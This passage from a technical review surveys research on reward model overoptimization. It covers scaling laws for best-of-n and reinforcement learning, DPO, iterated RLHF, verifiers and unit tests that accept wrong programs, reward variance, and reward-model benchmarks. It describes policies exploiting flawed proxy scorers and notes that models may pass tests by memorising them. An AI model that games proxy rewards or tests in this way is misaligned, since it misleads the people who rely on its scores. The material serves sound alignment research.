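In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope and β sets how quickly gains turn into losses. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats, or about n = 1,400. Halving β doubles the peak gain but moves it to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples, so an experiment with such a proxy would never reach the decline. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gain at a KL of 1 nat. It can't be the initial slope because that formula's slope is infinite at zero, and Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails near zero.

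The normal model from the theory section gives α a more concrete meaning. If true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, the gain from best-of-n is almost exactly proportional to d. The constant α is then about 1.3 times the product of the gold scores' standard deviation and their correlation with the proxy, both measured over the base policy's answers to a prompt, so it depends on the generator as well as the scorer. In this model β is zero, so a positive β measures how far actual results depart from the model. Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients similarly, attributing the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart.

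Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and β fell as proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size and only β varied. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which grew roughly in proportion to d. The published laws therefore describe the true reward, and there is no equally reliable law for the gap between proxy and true reward.

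More training data for the proxy raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Repeating 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while using 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. Weak evidence also suggested that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or amount of training data.

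Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at a given KL stayed the same, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at each KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Reinforcement learning compared with best-of-n

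Best-of-n chooses among answers sampled from the base policy, while reinforcement learning changes the policy, so its later candidates come from a different distribution. If the source of candidates matters, the two methods could overoptimize differently even against the same proxy reward.

Reinforcement learning (PPO) needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to make it decline. The KL of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, whereas the KL of PPO grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of PPO's KL may be unrelated to the score. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, which adds KL without adding any optimization.

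Plotting gold score against proxy score made the two methods look much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. Neither method was therefore better at every proxy score, and most of the difference on the KL plot came from how KL measures optimization.

This comparison matches the methods only on average proxy score, which Wahi's five-output example showed to be a weak control. The remaining difference between the methods could come from the spread of their scores, the kinds of answers they produce, or both.

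### Does a larger policy overoptimize sooner?

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. Reinforcement learning against a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

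They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. One explanation they suggest is that a larger policy imitates the human demonstrations in its training data more accurately, which improves its answers without making it a stronger optimizer.

This is evidence against the generator having a strong effect, at least when generators differ only in size. The test is narrow, though, because both policies were GPT-3 models trained on the same demonstrations and may have produced similar kinds of answers. The proxies also learned from a policy's own answers, so the experiment can't fully isolate the generator's effect.

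A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), found a large effect of policy size. It examined methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a reference model. The paper tested three such methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. It measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

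This win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With loose constraints, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was least prone to overoptimization.

The two studies are compatible because a DPO policy is also the scorer. DPO treats the change in an answer's log-probability during training as its reward. A larger policy is therefore also a larger scorer, and Gao and colleagues had already found that larger scorers are less prone to overoptimization.

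The win rates also didn't show which of the 2022 formulas applies to these methods. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but about the same error as a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) kept the scorer separate and tested four policy sizes, training models from the Qwen3 family to write short stories. The gold judge, which had 32 billion parameters, was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which one had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were trained to imitate its verdicts. Each policy then wrote pairs of new stories, a small judge chose between them, and the policy was trained on those choices with DPO.

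The small "thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while the small "answer-only" judges gave only the verdict. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smallest at about step 460, near the end of the run. The largest policy also had the highest peak. With an answer-only judge of the same size, larger policies did better, and the largest peaked at step 450.

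The table compares the two judges for each policy. Ratings use the chess Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds in a direct comparison.

| Policy size | Peak gold rating with answer-only judge, minus peak with thinking judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

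The same two judges appear in every row, so the advantage of one over the other depended on the policy that produced the candidates. There was no clear difference with the smallest policy, but the answer-only judge's lead with the largest corresponds to odds of nearly six to one.

This result doesn't directly contradict the 2022 finding, because Raychev and colleagues measured training in steps and Gao and colleagues measured it in KL. A large policy that moves further with each step could peak after fewer steps but at the same KL. The surviving KL records from the story experiment are too heavily processed to show whether this happened. The experiment also had only one training run for each combination of policy and judge, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

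The gold judge may also be biased. It gives verdicts without reasoning, like the answer-only judges it rated highly. A different judge with 235 billion parameters showed no clear preference when it compared stories from 4-billion-parameter policies, choosing the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases.

Accuracy on a fixed set of stories was a poor predictor of how well a judge trained a policy. Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories at every size, but they produced the lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one test, a thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

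One likely reason is that the policies' stories became very different from the human ones. At its peak, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the answer-only judge of the same size began 94% of its stories with the same line. The gold judge was also trained only on human stories, so its ratings of these stories may be unreliable.

### Retraining the scorer on new candidates

In practice, developers often collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, it gains (d/k)(α − β·log(d/k)) per round. The sum over all rounds is

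d(α − β·log d + β·log k).

Retraining therefore adds β·d·log k to the gold score. The peak becomes k times as high and k times as far from the base policy. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances from each round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with smaller models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. Each round used new preference data from 1,000 instructions and then 6,000 steps of PPO. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, a distance that best-of-n cannot reach in practice.

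When each round restarted from the base policy, this collapse had disappeared by the fourth round, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Some overoptimization remained, and the improvement slowed after three rounds.

The best results came from training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far, which gave later proxies more data. Extra data isn't the whole explanation, because Wolf and colleagues also prevented the collapse by training proxies on the newest comparisons alone, which kept the amount of data constant. The main change between the first and fourth rounds was then the source of the answers in the proxy's training data, which came from the base policy in the first round and from a policy that had already been optimized in the fourth. This comparison used four random seeds, half as many as the others.

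Results were much worse when each round continued from the previous round's policy, the setup the 2022 prediction assumes. The average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. However, the formula predicts an overall gain only if each round stops before it loses what it gained, and this policy overoptimized in both of the first two rounds. Overoptimized policies were also hard to repair, even with a better reward model.

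### How much optimization the data can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* relates the achievable gain to M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Its theory assumes that the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. If K is the allowed KL divergence, no method can raise the average gold reward by more than

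σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The paper also constructs a case that achieves a gain of the same order, so the gain scales roughly as √min(log M, K).

The term with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a particular prompt. The data carry no information about the rest. Even with perfect use of the data, one can therefore only pick the best of about 2pM known responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most √(2·log(2pM)) standard deviations above average. Once K exceeds log(2pM), further optimization can't raise the upper limit. The generator affects the limit only through σ and p, because the theory assumes that the base policy's choices provide no information about reward.

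The experiments tested the dependence on M. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A single reference model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The measure for each proxy was the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

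A straight line in √log M fitted these peaks closely. For the smallest proxy, its R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.992, compared with 0.990 for a line in log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The difference between √log M and log M was not statistically significant for that proxy, but √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

√log M grows very slowly, increasing by only 40% as M goes from 600 comparisons to 300,000. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, so a larger M also meant more varied training data. Adding comparisons another way, such as collecting more pairs for the same prompts, might produce a different curve.

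### Reweighting one pool of responses

The same paper reports that its law also holds for a second optimization method, exponential tilting. This method multiplies each response's probability under the base policy by e^(b·proxy reward), where a larger b means stronger optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The result is the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce if it optimized perfectly.

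Both methods, however, used the same 8,192 responses to each test prompt. Best-of-n weights each response by its rank, and tilting weights it by its proxy score. Neither method trained a policy or could select a response outside the pool. For the three proxies trained on noiseless labels, the R² values were 0.992, 0.989 and 0.972 with best-of-n, and 0.991, 0.989 and 0.970 with tilting. This agreement shows that the law doesn't depend on the exact weighting. It provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, which can produce text that the base policy almost never writes. Tilting can't exceed 9.0 nats on a pool of this size, whereas Wolf and colleagues' PPO runs exceeded 200 nats.

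Changing the weights can still prevent the decline in true reward. Khalaf and colleagues tested "soft" best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring responses a greater chance. A temperature setting controls how strongly the method favours high scores.

In the first experiment, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The proxy matched the true reward except on the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When the mismatch affected the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n at its best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around n = 50. At n = 50, ordinary best-of-n picks from the top 5% about 92% of the time.

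The second experiment used trained proxies with 44 million parameters and 12,600 responses per prompt from one 1.4-billion-parameter policy. When the true reward rose and then fell under best-of-n, soft selection at a suitable temperature reached the peak value without the later decline. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was to ignore it and choose at random. In both experiments, finding the right temperature required true rewards for a sample of responses, so an ordinary user of a reward model would need some other trusted measurement.

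### Penalizing unusual answers

Soft selection makes every high-scoring answer less likely to be chosen, including the good ones. A more precise method would reject only the answers that the scorer overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, a few such answers can make the loss from best-of-n grow in proportion to ε·√n until it levels off, where ε² is the scorer's average squared error under the base policy.

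A scorer with a small average error can still cause a large loss under best-of-n. Suppose its mean squared error is ε², all of it from one bad answer that has probability 1/n. The squared error on that answer is then n·ε², so the scorer can overrate it by ε·√n. When n is large, the answer will be among the n candidates about 63% of the time.

One defence is to keep the whole distribution of selected answers close to the base policy. This can prevent the decline, but *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, it seldom did better than ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of individual answers that look unusual.

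Its method trains a second network on typical answers from the base policy to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The predictions tend to be accurate for familiar kinds of answer and inaccurate for unfamiliar ones, so the method uses the size of the prediction error to measure how unusual an answer is. It subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy reward, and best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

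The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and true reward was whether the final answer was correct. The second network learned only from answers to GSM8K training problems. The tests covered new GSM8K problems, harder math problems from MATH-500, and varied reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
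|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

With the penalty, GSM8K accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak, compared with 7.7 points without it. On BigBench-Hard, the drop was 7.5 points with the penalty and 15.6 without it. The paper's text describes the GSM8K accuracy as rising steadily with n, but its figures show that a small decline remained.

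The benefit grew with the weight of the penalty. In a separate set of GSM8K runs, accuracy at n = 512 was 71.2% with no penalty, 72.5% with a penalty weight of 20%, 76.0% at 40%, and 81.0% at 80%. When the second network learned to predict the output of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

The second networks with the lowest prediction error gave slightly lower accuracy at large n, apparently because they could also predict the representations of unusual answers.

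The base policy and reward model were the same with and without the penalty, so the results suggest that much of the decline came from unusual answers that the reward model scored too highly. A generator that rarely wrote such answers should show less decline with the same reward model, but the experiment used only one generator.

Even when used alone, the penalty beat the reward model on all three tests, so it did more than correct the reward model's mistakes. It worked alone because typical answers were more often correct. Some of this advantage may come from formatting, since the prompts asked for the final answer in a set format and typical answers tended to follow it. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

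## One scorer applied to many generating models

When Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of GPT-3 policy, the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But the two policies were closely related. Other researchers have since applied a single scorer to the output of many language models, and its errors varied greatly with the model that wrote the candidates.

Most of these studies use a verifier, which accepts or rejects each candidate instead of ranking them all. The proxy reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the candidate and 0 otherwise, and the true reward is 1 if the candidate is correct and 0 otherwise. If a system returns only accepted candidates, its average proxy-true gap is the share of returned candidates that are wrong.

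### Weaker models and unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used unit tests to verify programs written by language models. A unit test runs a program on a sample input and checks the result. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python problems with a few unit tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the same problems. Stroebl and colleagues accepted programs that passed the original tests and counted them as correct only if they also passed the extended ones. The models ranged from the small Vicuna-7B to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and each wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and at least 50 per MBPP problem.

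One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that returned them but also converted each one to an integer. The program passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. The share that were wrong fell almost linearly as a model's overall accuracy rose, even across model families. This limits what a weak model can achieve by resampling, or drawing programs until one passes. Drawing more programs raises the chance that one passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing programs, the weak model cannot catch up with any amount of sampling. This was true of many of the models when compared with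 GPT-4o.

Much of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor. Fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems in the analysis. The difference between weak and strong models was larger on these problems.

### Two ways of counting false positives

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reused these programs and reported a seemingly opposite pattern, in which wrong programs from stronger models passed the original HumanEval tests more often. The share of wrong programs that passed, or false positive rate, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between this rate and accuracy was 0.97, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, and the same pattern held for three models tested on harder programming-contest problems.

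Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier result, and both papers use the term "false positive rate", but they calculate it differently. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Iyengar used the standard definition, which is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept.

Both patterns can hold at once because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. The table combines Iyengar's two false positive rates with illustrative solve rates of 5% and 90%, on the assumption that the tests accept every correct program.

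| For every 10,000 programs | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all accepted | 500 | 9,000 |
| Wrong | 9,500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong but accepted | 143 (1.5% of wrong programs) | 310 (31% of wrong programs) |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 22% | 3% |

The tests are about twenty times as likely to accept a wrong program from the stronger model as one from the weaker model, yet the stronger model's accepted programs are far more reliable. Even if the tests accepted every wrong program from the stronger model, only 10% of its accepted programs would be wrong, less than half the weaker model's share.

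The same figures show the ceiling on resampling. Iyengar derives a formula for a system that draws N candidates and returns a random accepted one. If a candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a, and accepted at all with probability s, the system returns a correct answer with probability

(a/s)·(1 − (1−s)^N).

The factor a/s is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and the other factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. For the weaker model in the table, their product is 5% with one candidate, 38% with ten and 78% with a hundred, and more candidates don't raise it further. The stronger model is correct 90% of the time on its first attempt.

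### When further sampling does harm

In this formula, the chance of returning a correct answer never falls as N grows, so the result is a plateau, not overoptimization. Best-of-n favours the candidates its scorer overrates most, which a verifier that only accepts or rejects cannot do.

Stroebl and colleagues did find a decline when they penalized wrong programs. The system returned the first program to pass within K attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a set number of points, and returning nothing earned zero. When the penalty was 4 points, the best K was at most 5 for all four models tested, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Code Llama.

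The reason is that easy problems drop out early. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy problems make up 58% of the total. Llama's programs are correct 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones, so 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong. Most problems still unsolved after that are hard, so the share rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

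The measured increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command families. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive explanation for this difference.

### Why a stronger model's mistakes pass more often

Iyengar's false positive rate may rise with stronger models because they make subtler mistakes, or because they fail on different problems. Suppose the tests accept 1% of wrong programs on well-tested problems and 50% on poorly tested ones, whichever model wrote them. If a weak model makes 5% of its mistakes on the poorly tested problems, its false positive rate is about 3%. If a strong model makes 60% of its mistakes there, its rate is about 30%. Iyengar calculated the rate for each problem separately, so problems with many wrong programs don't dominate the result. But a strong model makes no mistakes on many problems, so its average still covers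 a different set of problems than a weak model's.

Faulty answer keys can have a similar effect. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP problems on which every accepted program, from every model, failed the extended tests. The main cause was a bug in how those tests compared large numbers. Such a problem creates apparent false positives for any model whose programs pass the original tests, and these make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors because it makes few real ones. Iyengar lists 399 MBPP problems in the data, compared with the 321 that Stroebl and colleagues kept, so the MBPP correlation may include some of these faulty cases.

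Models may also have seen the original tests during training. A model that had memorized the tests could write programs that passed them without solving the general problem. Stroebl and colleagues did not investigate this.

### Re-tuning the threshold for each generator

A reward model produces a score, so a developer who wants a yes-or-no decision has to choose a threshold. This makes it possible to test whether a scorer is worse at separating one model's right and wrong answers or just gives all of that model's answers higher scores.

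Iyengar ran this test with 19 reward models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. With a fixed threshold, wrong answers from the 70B model passed more often than wrong answers from the 8B model for 16 of the 19 reward models. If neither direction were more likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

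Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers now passed more often for only 9 of the 19 reward models, about what chance would produce. Iyengar concludes that the reward models had shifted the larger model's whole score distribution upwards, for both right and wrong answers.

If a scorer gives all of a larger model's answers higher scores, a threshold set for a smaller model will accept a larger share of the larger model's wrong answers. Suppose the smaller model's wrong answers have an average score of 0 and its correct answers an average of 2, both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 0.72 accepts 90% of the correct answers and 24% of the wrong ones. If the larger model's answers all score 0.5 higher, the same threshold accepts 41% of its wrong answers. Raising the threshold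 to 1.22 brings that back to 24% while still accepting 90% of the correct ones.

Adding a constant to every score from a single generator does not change which answer best-of-n selects, because selection depends only on how the candidates rank. But when candidates from several models are pooled, a model whose answers all receive an extra half point will have them selected more often than their quality justifies.

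The test is limited evidence that the choice of generator is harmless. It covers one pair of related models, and it counts how many reward models showed a difference without measuring the size of the difference. It also uses a threshold that 90% of correct answers pass, while best-of-n with a large n depends on the few highest-scoring answers, so two generators could look alike at that threshold and still differ in their highest scores.

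Re-tuning also requires a sample of each generator's answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar therefore advises remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the generator changes.

### Fifteen verifiers and fifteen generators

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, ran a much larger comparison. They used GPT-4o and 14 open language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both a generator and a verifier. As a verifier, a model wrote out its reasoning about an answer and then judged it correct or incorrect, without seeing the answer key. The test set had 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language.

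Each generator answered every problem 64 times. Zhou and colleagues kept eight of these answers for checking, four right and four wrong where possible. To compare how well verifiers catch mistakes, they used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once. Differences between generators therefore could not come from failing on different problems, as they might in the HumanEval comparison.

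The effect remained, with Qwen2.5-72B accepting 32% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same general pattern in all three subject areas. It also held with different instructions to the verifier and with a larger, 235-billion-parameter model.

Zhou and colleagues link the effect to how visible the mistakes are. In the cases they examined, weak generators contradicted themselves or made other surface-level errors. Strong generators tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A separate language model searched the solutions for surface-level errors and found fewer in those from stronger generators. This evidence is a correlation across models. A more direct test would add or remove surface-level errors in otherwise identical solutions.

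Verifiers also accepted more of the stronger generators' correct answers. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a mild effect, since most verifiers already accepted more than 70% of correct answers from any generator. But a single large shift in how convincing answers appear could explain both this small increase and the larger one for wrong answers. Suppose a verifier accepts an answer when its normally distributed estimate of the answer's quality passes a threshold, and that it accepts 80% of a weak generator's correct answers. A shift large enough to raise its acceptance of wrong answers from 32% to 83% would raise its acceptance of correct ones only to 99%, because it already accepted most of them. These results could therefore be a version of the calibration effect that Iyengar found in reward models. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers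 gives no score to recalibrate.

### Can a weaker generator catch up?

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much a fixed verifier, GPT-4o, helped different generators. They compared the accuracy of all of a generator's answers with the accuracy of those that GPT-4o accepted. On 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty, the accuracy of Google's Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points below that of the larger Gemma2-27B before filtering out the rejected answers and 2.5 points below afterwards. On the full sets of problems, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model.

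This looks more hopeful for weak models than the results on unit tests, but the same arithmetic explains both. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by

(share of correct answers accepted) / (share of wrong answers accepted).

Assuming that Qwen2.5-72B accepts every correct answer, its false positive rates make this factor 3.1 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 1.2 for answers from Qwen3-32B. If the weaker generator started at 50% accuracy and the stronger at 70%, filtering would bring them to 76% and 74%, putting the weaker one slightly ahead. In the unit-test example, the factors are 67 and 3.2, which is an even greater advantage for the weaker model, but it still finishes behind because it starts at 5% accuracy and the stronger model starts at 90%.

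Which generator has the larger proxy-true gap therefore depends on both the verifier's errors and the difference in solve rates. A verifier can be much worse at catching a strong model's mistakes than a weak model's and still return more reliable answers from the strong model.

### Checking the same answer more than once

Repeating a check does little to reduce a high false positive rate if the verifier keeps missing the same mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses systems that return an answer only if several checks all accept it. In this analysis, the false positive rate varies from one wrong answer to another, so the wrong answers that pass the early checks are the ones most likely to pass the later ones.

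More checks cannot remove mistakes that the verifier never catches. Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct and the checks always accept those. If 10% of the wrong answers pass every time, at most 91% of the returned answers can be correct. If 30% do, the limit is 77%. Han therefore recommends measuring a verifier on mistakes made by the generator it will actually check, because artificial mistakes or another model's may be easier to catch.

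Iyengar's data include a case where repeated judging failed. Eight language models judged answers by Llama 3.1 70B to the MATH-500 problems, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of its 11,015 wrong answers. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about a quarter and raised the accuracy of the returned answers by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of candidates. The generator and the judges were the same in both cases, so the task also affects whether repeated judging helps.

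### How reward variance depends on the policy

A generator can also affect how well a scorer works for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines this in reinforcement learning. A policy learns from differences between its answers' scores, so it has almost no signal to follow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, even if the reward model ranks all the answers perfectly.

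Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, with other factors held fixed. Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. The bound applies to both proxy and true reward. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to one excellent answer and −1 to all others. If the policy writes the excellent answer 10% of the time, the reward variance is 0.36. If it writes that answer once in a million attempts, the variance is 0.000004, and the minimum training time is about 45 times as long.

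A further theorem uses two such reward models, each rewarding a different good answer. One group of starting policies has a reasonable chance of writing the first good answer but almost never writes the second, and the other group does the reverse. Each reward model trains one group quickly but can be arbitrarily slow to train the other. All the policies start with the same average true reward, so the difference in speed doesn't come from some being better than others. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each complete answer separately and that training uses exact averages, neither of which is true of real language models.

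The theorem is about the speed of learning, and slow learning delays both improvement and overoptimization. If the scorer's rewards vary little across a policy's answers, the policy could therefore seem resistant to overoptimization on a plot against training steps because it has changed very little. Reward variance has no direct effect on best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of the answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n.

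### Experiments on reward variance

Their first experiment trained one policy, Pythia-2.8B, against several scorers. ArmoRM, a high-quality public reward model, supplied the true reward. Five proxy scorers learned from different mixtures of answers, some written by the policy and some taken from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Another scorer ranked answers in the same order as ArmoRM but gave them scores that were closer together on half of the prompts. The table shows three of the five mixtures. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a scorer ranks in the same order as ArmoRM.

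| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The table also shows how much a scorer's accuracy can depend on the source of the answers. The proxy trained only on UltraFeedback judged 76.2% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy it was meant to train. Of the five proxies, it was the most accurate on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the policy's own answers.

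The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For about the first full pass through the training prompts, training on one proxy even worked better than training directly on ArmoRM. With longer training, true reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and could fall.

Across the six reward models other than ArmoRM, variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the increase in proxy reward after half a pass through the training prompts, and 0.834 with the increase in true reward. Accuracy on UltraFeedback had a correlation of −0.507 with the increase in true reward, partly because the six included the perfectly accurate but squeezed scorer. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the increase in true reward, 0.940.

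The correlation between variance and the increase in true reward was weaker in repeat experiments. It was 0.409 with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, 0.391 when a different model supplied the true reward, and 0.259 when the policy's initial training used the same data as the reward models. In that last case, the five proxies had similar variances, so there was less difference to detect. Correlations across six reward models are imprecise in any case.

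In the second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four public reward models. As the theorem had suggested, the reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the highest true reward.

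### Benchmarks that give each scorer one rating

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, which tests how well it picks the best answer from a fixed set. That score is useful only if reward models rank in roughly the same order regardless of which model generates the answers.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, with answers from 20 language models and some written by people. In most categories, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models and found that their benchmark scores correlated strongly with their performance when they were used for best-of-n sampling.

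The ratings predicted results less reliably for reinforcement learning. A reward model worked well there only if its base model was from the same lineage as the policy. Otherwise, even a highly rated reward model could produce much worse results. One possible reason is low reward variance. Another is that a reward model may be less accurate on text unlike that of its own family.

Earlier benchmarks gave mixed evidence on whether a reward model's rating predicts the results of optimizing against it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, higher ratings on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that its own ratings did predict gains from best-of-n in maths and programming, but it tested this with a single policy, Tulu-2-13B, so it couldn't show whether the ranking would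 hold for other policies.

The ranking of scorers can change while a policy trains, because the policy's answers change. In their story-writing experiment, Raychev and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with an off-the-shelf thinking judge instead of one specialized to imitate the gold judge. The policy trained with the specialized judge reached the higher peak, a gold rating of 803, but by step 460 its rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge.

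## Evidence from molecule and protein design

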